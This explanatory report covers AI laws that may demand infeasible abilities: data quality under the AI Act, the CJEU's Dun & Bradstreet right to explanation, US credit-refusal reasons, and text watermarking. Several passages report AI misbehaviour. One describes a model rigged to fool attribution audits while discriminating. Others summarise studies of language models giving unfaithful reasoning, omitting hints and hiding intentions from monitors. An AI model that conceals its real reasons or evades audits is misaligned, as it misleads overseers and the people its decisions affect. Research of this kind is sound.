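# AI laws that require technical abilities nobody yet has

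## What it means for a law to require an ability that does not exist

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which became the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. Article 10 of the proposal required the data behind certain AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The researcher Fiazza objected that it was "not presently known how to fulfill the bill", a passage Liza quoted a year later in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*.

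Other AI rules raise the same difficulty. Legislators have ordered firms to give reasons for a model's decisions, to mark generated text so that others can detect it, and to secure systems against attack. In each case, engineers have doubted that any method will work. The feasibility gap is the distance between what a law requires and what the best available method can reliably do. It can close if researchers find a better method or if legislators demand less, as they did here. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data sets to be only "sufficiently representative", and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

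### The laws in outline

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It bans a few uses and permits high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score creditworthiness, only under strict conditions. It imposes transparency duties on others, including systems that generate synthetic images or text. Most AI systems face few rules or none. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and AI in computer games as examples.

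Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the tool's maker is the provider. Providers of high-risk systems must satisfy Articles 9 to 15. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) summarises these articles as covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A breach can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other firms build their products.

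In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They mainly require these developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents.

### Results and procedures

An outcome duty requires a firm to achieve a result, while a process duty requires it to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the result. Article 10 contains both. One paragraph requires data governance practices, including an examination for possible biases, which a provider can always carry out, even if it finds little. The next paragraph requires the data sets to be representative, which examining them cannot ensure.

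Only a duty to achieve an outcome can strictly demand the impossible, since anyone can carry out a procedure such as writing a risk assessment. But a firm can complete every step of a required procedure while the outcome the law is meant to secure gets worse. Paul and Nandy illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. The firm assesses the chatbot before launch. Three weeks later, its engineers rebuild the index of documents the chatbot draws its answers from, and the rate of fabricated answers rises from 4% to 9%. The underlying model has not changed, so the rebuild does not clearly count as the "substantial modification" that would require the firm to assess the system again.

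Real statutes blur the line between process duties and outcome duties. A duty to take "appropriate measures" is worded as a process duty, but it also involves an outcome, because someone must decide how much the measures have to achieve. Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, which is an outcome duty without a number, and Paul and Nandy observe that whoever builds the test has to set the pass mark. The American state laws are closer to process duties. They require a developer to describe how it handles severe risks, and a truthful description of a weak test can still meet that requirement.

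### Why a requirement may be infeasible

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, gives the fullest analysis of how technical limits can make a rule fail. It defines technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions" for implementing a proposal, and describes three ways a proposal can lack it.

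The technology a law requires may not exist. One paper gave the example of watermarks, hidden patterns in generated content that a matching detector can find. It described their reliability as heavily disputed, especially for text.

Experts may also disagree about what a law's goal means in technical terms, and fairness is the standard example. Many American companies test hiring software against a rule of thumb from the federal employment regulator. Under this rule, selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate is a warning sign. Guha and colleagues point out that the rule is only guidance and conflicts with many other technical definitions of fairness, so software that passes this test can fail another respectable one.

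Meeting one goal may also damage another. An auditor checking whether a system treats racial groups differently needs data on race, but privacy law discourages agencies from holding it. When a presidential order told US federal agencies to assess racial disparities in their work, 21 out of 25 reported that data problems hindered them.

On this account, a duty to explain every prediction faces all three obstacles: explanation methods work poorly on modern systems, specialists disagree about which method is right, and an explainable model may be less accurate.

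Because this definition requires "consensus", a method that works but that half the field rejects would count as infeasible. That can be defended, since a regulator has to give thousands of firms the same instruction. But the definition covers two different kinds of problem. One is a missing technology, which research may supply. The other is disagreement about values, such as which conception of fairness a society ought to adopt. No experiment will settle that, but a legislator can immediately shrink the gap by choosing one.

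### How detectors err

Many AI duties require detecting something, such as generated text, misuse or a misbehaving model. A false positive is a case that the detector wrongly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent or unmarked cases that it flags. A false negative is a case that it should have flagged but didn't. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that should be flagged. People tend to forget the base rate, but it largely determines how likely a flag is to be correct.

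Take a detector of AI-written essays that is right 80% of the time, on human and AI essays alike, and give it 1,000 essays of which 100 are AI-written. It flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 180 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Of the 260 accused, then, 180 are innocent. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of true cases that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

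bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If half the essays are AI-written, 80% of the essays the detector flags are AI-written. With the same detector, that share falls to 31% if one essay in ten is AI-written, and to 4% if one in a hundred is. An accuracy figure alone can be even more misleading. If one essay in five is AI-written, a program that never flags anything is right 80% of the time.

### Impossible, missing, unreliable or expensive

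When a firm protests that it cannot comply, it may mean any of four things.

Some demands are impossible in principle. Suppose the detector above looks for likely loan defaulters and has the same error rates in two groups of applicants, but half of one group will default and only a tenth of the other. A flag is then right 80% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second. When default rates differ, no detector that produces false positives can have both equal error rates and flags that are equally likely to be right, so a law that required both would be impossible to meet. Better engineering would help only if it eliminated false positives. Guha and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

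Other demands are not ruled out, but nobody yet has a dependable way to meet them. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) give the example of remote attestation, which means proving facts about a model or its training data to someone who is not allowed to inspect either. They list several attempts but still class it as an open problem.

The essay detector is one of the methods that are possible but unreliable. Whether such a method satisfies a legal duty depends on what the law uses its output for. A teacher could reasonably use the detector to choose which essays to read twice, but using its output as the sole ground for a penalty would be indefensible.

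Finally, a demand may be possible to meet but expensive. A large platform may make millions of predictions a day, and Guha and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose something about each one could be prohibitively expensive. Firms have an obvious motive to claim that such demands cannot be met.

A single phrase can fall into several of these categories. Making a few thousand loan records "free of errors" is a matter of expense, since clerks can check each entry against a document. For a vast body of unlabelled text, Liza argues, it is unclear what would count as an error, because no human has assigned a correct answer. "Complete" is even harder to satisfy, because, according to Liza, there is no theory of how much data a system needs, so nobody can show that a data set has enough. Fiazza raised the problem in medical robotics, where some rare pathologies and unusual anatomy will always be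 missing from the data.

A law might demand proof that a model will never cause harm. Read literally, this is impossible in principle, because the same correct statement about a lethal dose can help a nurse or a poisoner, and no proof about the model can cover what its readers do. If the law replaced "harm" with a precisely defined property of the outputs, meeting the demand would be an engineering problem that might be solvable. Testing cannot replace the proof, because a finite set of tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the research of the time and found no robust way to establish comprehensively whether a model was harmless.

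### Outsiders and adversaries

A law may require something that a firm can do but that nobody else can check. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a study of the checklists that governments use when they buy AI, states that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." Under the AI Act, a developer whose model's training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must generally notify the Commission. Any competent developer can count the operations and send the notification. But Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for regulators to verify whether somebody was training a large model.

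It also matters whether a method still works when someone tries to defeat it. A student who suspects that the teacher runs a detector will reword the essay, and the 80% figure no longer applies if the developer measured it on unaltered essays. Any method aimed at people with a reason to evade it therefore needs two figures, one for ordinary use and one under attack. The second figure is the one that matters for duties about security or misuse.

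### Open problems that the AI Act presupposes

In 2024 Bill Marino, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, listed requirements in the Act that researchers did not yet know how to meet, at least without serious trade-offs. The table shows his list, and its last column classifies each item using the distinctions above, which are not Marino's.

| Article | What it requires | Problem that Marino identified | Main kind of difficulty |
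|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Evaluation of risks | Safety evaluation is an open problem | Missing or unreliable methods |
| 10 | Detection of bias in data | Bias detection is an open problem | Disagreement about meaning |
| 10 | Removal of errors from data | Arguably unattainable | Cost, or disagreement about meaning |
| 14 | People able to interpret outputs correctly and monitor the system | No agreed definition or test of explainability; tools fail on large language models | All three of Guha and colleagues' kinds |
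| 15 | Robustness and resistance to attack | Manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) | No method that survives an adversary |
| 74 | Access to training data for authorities | Unworkable where training data stay scattered across many devices | Conflict between goals |
| 10 and 15 | Data governance, accuracy, robustness | No agreed technical standards | Disagreement about meaning |

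Marino described a further problem, which he called the "closed-box conundrum". Many providers build their products on another firm's model, which they can query but not inspect. They are still responsible for the model's accuracy and the quality of its training data, and they have no way to check any documentation the supplier gives them.

The list is two years old, and the field changes quickly. Marino and Lane repeated much of it in 2026, naming transparency, human oversight, data quality, robustness, explainability and security as unsolved. But the works they cite for these items date mostly from 2020 to 2024, so the list is useful for choosing which abilities to check but is weaker evidence of what remains impossible in late 2026.

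Some supposed gaps also come from misreading the statute. Paul and Nandy admit that an earlier version of their paper made this mistake. It treated documenting every item in a training set of a trillion words or word fragments as an infeasible demand of the Act. The Act requires only a general description of the data and, from the makers of general-purpose models, a "sufficiently detailed summary".

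## Explaining automated decisions

Laws that require firms to explain automated decisions differ over who must explain, to whom and in how much detail. The three that matter most for AI are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law; the EU's AI Act; and the American law on credit refusals. None requires a firm to publish its algorithm, and the EU's highest court has held that publishing it would not be enough to explain a decision.

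### A refused phone contract

The GDPR lets computers make significant decisions about people without human involvement only in certain cases. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this requires an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

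A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The operator made the final decision, but the rules still covered the agency's score. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) points to an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it.

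CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the judges thought this didn't adequately show how it had arrived at her score. The agency disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, and CK went to court again.

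The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed the data about CK that the agency had processed, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. There were grounds for suspicion because the agency had sent CK a score indicating very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of €10 a month.

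The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In February 2025 the judges answered that it confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judges reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

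The same purpose means that a firm can't comply by providing only a complex formula, however accurate, which most people can't read, or a description of every computing step, which isn't concise. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data the firm used and how it used them.

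Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its two assessments of CK differed. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with this rule. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the provision has not been repealed, but Austrian authorities and courts must no longer apply it.

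The ruling only partly answered the question that mattered most in CK's case. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to tell if it was true. The Court of Justice replied that she may check the personal data used in the decision, but it did not say how anyone should establish that the procedure a firm describes is the one it applied.

### The AI Act and American credit law

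The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone, while the AI Act also covers those where a person makes the final choice. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page lets anyone significantly affected by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer, if the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

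Article 86 is easy to satisfy if read narrowly. A bank could say that a model produced a score, that an employee reviewed the file, and that income and debt counted most. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues for a broader reading guided by the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. On this reading, an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. BEUC asked for official guidelines and warned that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation". But BEUC may expect too much of an explanation. Biased data show up in comparisons across many applicants, and even a perfect account of one refusal might not reveal them.

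The deployer usually depends on the provider to understand how the system works. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output. The people who oversee the system must also be able to interpret it. The provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a system has no such ability, the provider may have little to describe, but the deployer must still give the explanation.

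The Digital Omnibus postponed both the duties of providers of high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

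American law is older and covers less. When a lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to a statement containing "the specific reasons" for the refusal. Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Act, the lender must give its principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low.

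The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must mention it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The GDPR, by contrast, requires an account of the procedure.

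### Attribution and counterfactuals

Engineers have two main techniques for producing such explanations. One is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, or features. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used tool based on these values.

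The calculation starts from a baseline, such as an average applicant. It replaces the baseline's features with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each replacement. Because the order can matter, it does this for every possible order and then averages the movements for each feature. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

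φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

Suppose a lender deducts 60 points for a short credit history, 25 for debt, and 30 more for having both. If the calculation counts history first, it attributes 60 points to history and 55 to debt. If it counts debt first, it attributes 25 to debt and 90 to history. Averaging the two results gives 75 for history and 40 for debt, which splits the extra 30 points equally. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the lender's rule doesn't require it.

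Somebody must also decide what value an absent feature takes. If the software draws values at random from other applicants, it may score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. If it draws only from similar applicants, it can attribute much of a decision to a feature the model never uses, such as a postcode, merely because that feature correlates with income. A lender that named the postcode as a reason would break the CFPB's rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

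A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the result. A rejected applicant might be told, for example, that she would have got the loan without a particular debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the technique in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, with the GDPR in mind. The developer chooses the desired result and a measure of distance, d, between the real applicant, x, and altered versions of her, x′. The software then searches for the nearest altered version that the model would accept, which is the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) while f(x′) ≥ t, where f is the model and t is the pass mark.

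The developer can do this by running the model on altered data, without understanding how it works, and anyone else who can run the model can check the answer. The hard part is choosing d, which measures the size of a change. The developer has to decide whether €1,000 of debt is a larger change than a year of credit history, and can't get the answer from the model. Wachter and colleagues suggested scaling each feature by how much it usually varies across the population. Developers may also need to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

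The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the personal data comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which mentions only what would have to change for the decision to be different. This makes the GDPR duty more feasible than it first appears, since a firm can test such statements even on a model it doesn't understand. But a counterfactual can omit data that weighed heavily in the decision, and the Court also wanted people to understand which of their data the firm had used.

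### One refusal with two main reasons

A simpler lender might make no extra deduction for having both problems. Everyone starts with 665 points and needs 600, and each deduction applies in full or not at all. An applicant who loses 60 points for a short credit history and 25 for debt is left with 580, 20 points short.

With a clean record as the baseline, the Shapley values are exactly the points she lost. History accounts for 60 of the 85 points, or 71%, so it is the main reason by attribution. But the smallest change that would reverse the refusal is clearing the debt, which would raise her score to 605. Both statements are true, so even complete knowledge of a very simple model doesn't determine which factor is "the reason" for the refusal.

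The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B lets a lender pick the principal reasons in either of two ways, or in any other way that gives substantially similar results. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or it may instead compare her with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that a fifth of all applicants have a short history and two fifths have debt, so that the average deductions are 12 points for a short history and 10 for debt. Those just above the pass mark, with 605 points, all have a short history and no debt.

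| Method | Points for short history | Points for debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values against a clean record | 60 | 25 | History |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 48 | 15 | History |
| Shortfall against applicants just above the pass mark | 0 | 25 | Debt |
| Smallest change that reverses the refusal | none needed | 25 | Debt |

The lender in this example can name both factors. If there were thirty, the choice of method would determine which ones the applicant hears about, since the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The methods suit different questions, because an applicant who wants to borrow next month needs to know about the debt, while one who suspects the lender of penalising young people needs to know about the history. A legislator could close this part of the feasibility gap by choosing which question the notice must address,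 just as they could choose between competing definitions of fairness.

### How often the methods disagree

Real models have more features, and the features interact, so there is more room for disagreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then ran six attribution methods on models trained on credit, criminal justice, text and image data, and compared the features each method ranked highest. The methods often disagreed on which features mattered, their order, and even whether a feature counted for or against a result. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, most had no principled way to choose between them, and picked a favourite method or said they didn't know.

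Counterfactual explanations are no better. In *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) applied 12 methods to 40 data sets and generated about 192,000 explanations. They found high levels of disagreement, and pointed out that a firm with several valid explanations to choose from could include or leave out almost any feature it liked. A lender could therefore omit an embarrassing factor from its letters even though everything in them was true.

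Two methods can disagree because one has made an error or because they answer different questions, as in the example of the debt, so these results don't mean that the methods are broken. The figures don't distinguish between these causes. The difference matters to a regulator because an error might break the law, while a different choice of question might be lawful.

### Intelligible and faithful explanations

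An explanation is intelligible if its recipient can understand it, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. The expert's formula in CK's case would have been faithful but hard for her to follow. The agency's phrase about equal weighting was easy to follow, but it accompanied a good score and could not explain a refusal. The Court of Justice required both qualities, since the explanation must be concise and describe the procedure "actually applied".

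A firm can judge intelligibility by showing the letter to some customers. Faithfulness is harder to test, and a dishonest firm can exploit that. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that discriminated by race when it assessed real people. Attribution tools feed a model many artificial variations of a case. This model detected those unrealistic inputs and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools often reported harmless reasons. An auditor who relied on the tools alone could have approved the model.

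Language models make the difference between a clear explanation and an accurate one much more visible, because they can explain themselves in fluent prose. A firm that uses one to screen job applications can ask it for reasons and forward the reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal computations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model gave the right answer, but when asked how it got there, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, instead of the computation it had performed.

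Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Further training on hard tasks at first made the reasoning more faithful, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

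*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring, where explanation rights are meant to apply. The models received realistic information about the employer and CVs that differed only in details suggesting race or sex. Interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, generally in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. A rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have had an intelligible explanation that left out the one factor they could sue over.

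Other tests gave lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini but on only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model mentioned hints only a quarter of the time, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

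Written reasoning also seems more reliable when a model needs it to complete a task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. Judging a CV is rarely that hard, so a model can form a preference without writing anything down and justify it afterwards. All these studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not hold for the models of late 2026. But the studies show that a firm cannot assume its model's stated reasons are the real ones, and would have to test them by changing the inputs and seeing how the decisions change.

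### A lender that does not understand its model

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender's duty to give reasons for its decisions applies "regardless of the technology used". A lender may not use an algorithm for a decision if the algorithm's complexity prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It cannot defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own methods.

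A footnote on attribution tools noted that they only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This standard is demanding and slightly unclear. An engineer can confirm that software has calculated Shapley values correctly for a given baseline, but there is no agreed measurement of the "real" reasons against which to validate the choice of baseline.

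The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 companion on the sample forms lenders use for their notices. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The bureau complained that much of its past guidance had misread the statutes, but it did not cite the circular as an example. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

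The Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and Regulation B still requires those reasons to be accurate, with no exception for complicated models. A court could therefore reach the circular's conclusion without citing it, and NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation. The bureau has since amended Regulation B on other points. Those changes took effect in July 2026 and, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. The circular's withdrawal mainly removed the bureau's warning to lenders, which makes federal enforcement somewhat less likely.

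### Whether simpler models are the answer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that firms largely create this difficulty themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she proposed that they use models simple enough for people to follow, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. Such a model is its own explanation, so it doesn't need a separate approximation that might misrepresent it. One of her examples, a rule that predicts rearrest using only age, sex and the number of previous offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team built an interpretable model of loan default that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

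This reply is strong for ordinary lending. The data are a table of meaningful quantities, and a lender that can get nearly the same accuracy from a scorecard can hardly claim that giving accurate reasons is technically impossible. The scorecard may be somewhat less accurate, which would cost the lender money, but that is an objection to the expense of complying.

Even with a simple model, it can be unclear which reason is the principal one, as it was for the lender with two deductions, which used a scorecard. Customers also can't always understand an interpretable model. A scorecard with 200 entries is open to inspection, but sending it to CK would have been much like sending her the formula. A phone operator's rule may be simply to refuse anyone below a certain score, but all the complexity is in the score, which the operator buys from somebody else. The CFPB's interpretation addresses part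 of this problem by saying that a lender must disclose the specific reasons for its own refusal, not just the key factors behind a credit score.

The reply is weakest where the input is free text, speech or images. A language model can interpret a covering letter better than any short list of rules can. An employer could have people or a language model extract a few defined facts from each application, such as years of experience, and enter them in a scorecard. The scoring would then be transparent, but any errors or bias in the extraction would remain hidden. If the employer lets the language model judge the whole letter, it has no simple model to use instead and no dependable way to learn the language model's reasons. Some would conclude that the employer should not use the language model for such decisions at all.

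## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

A provider can mark its model's output without understanding why the model produced it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers must therefore achieve a result, subject to that feasibility clause, which they rely on most heavily for text.

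These marks are meant to be read by machines. The Act separately requires deployers to put visible labels on deepfakes and on published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, text needs no label if someone legally responsible for its publication has genuinely reviewed it. Providers must still mark such text, unless their AI only assists with standard editing.

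The duty to mark began on 2 August 2026 for systems that entered the EU market from that date. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Deployers got no extension for their labels. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots people used that summer were older systems.

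### Two readings of the four properties

The Act does not define "effective", "robust", "reliable" or "interoperable". *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives them technical meanings. A method is effective if it can tell AI-generated text from human text, and robust if the mark survives editing. It is reliable if it works consistently across different kinds of text and the mark is hard for outsiders to forge. It is interoperable if the same detection procedure works on text from any provider's system.

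In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply, which uses some of these words differently. Under its rules for detection tools, according to the law firm PLMJ, a tool is effective if people can access its results and understand them. The Code sets no numerical measure of this. It treats correctly identifying AI-generated content as part of reliability instead. A provider and a regulator could therefore agree that a detector must be effective but disagree about whether effectiveness depends on how much AI-generated text it detects.

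Under Puccetti's definitions, existing methods came close to meeting each requirement individually, but no single method met them all. The main conflict is between robustness and protection against forgery, because a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. If someone deletes the word "not" from a chatbot's advice about a medicine, the watermark will probably remain, and the dangerous advice will appear to come from the provider. A digital signature prevents this, because any change to the text makes it invalid, but it is easily lost.

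### Signed metadata

Metadata are data about a file that travel with it but that the viewer doesn't see. Anthropic, OpenAI and camera manufacturers use an open metadata standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

When a model produces an image, the provider's software writes a short statement of where the image came from and computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anything in the image did. The software then signs both with a private key, a secret number that only the provider holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the provider signed them, and recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the image since.

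Forging such a signature without the private key is practically impossible, so false positives are hardly a concern. But the metadata often disappear. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that ordinary handling, such as uploading or screenshotting a picture, can separate it from its metadata.

OpenAI therefore also puts a watermark in the image itself. Since May 2026 it has used SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, alongside C2PA. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company extended SynthID to audio in July. Anyone can check supported images and audio with OpenAI's public tool. Text is harder to mark because a paragraph pasted into an email has no file to hold metadata, so any mark has to be in the words.

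### Watermarks in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could easily continue with "overcast" or "grey", and the reader will rarely care which.

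To watermark text, the software chooses each word using a number calculated from a secret key and the last few words, instead of an ordinary random number. The result looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit it.

This family of methods goes back to a proposal that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022 and developed at OpenAI. For each candidate word i, which the model has given the probability pᵢ, the software calculates from the key and the preceding words a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. It then writes the word with the largest value of

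rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The formula gives 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the software writes "grey". The key produces other numbers in other contexts, and over many contexts the software still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and the detector looks for this. In unmarked text, r averages 0.5. When the software picks between two equally likely words, the chosen word's r averages two thirds. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1, the average is 0.5 and the word shows no trace of the watermark. The detector needs only the text and the key, and doesn't have to run the model.

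Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It follows the same principle but picks each word through a kind of knockout tournament among candidates, in which the key decides each match. According to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Google has marked text from its Gemini models this way since 2024. To test whether the watermark made the writing worse, Google DeepMind used it on some of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

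The watermark is weakest where the model has few options for the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key cannot influence the choice. Anthropic says that factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than other text, and that short passages may contain too few choices for the watermark to be detected.

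### A simplified example

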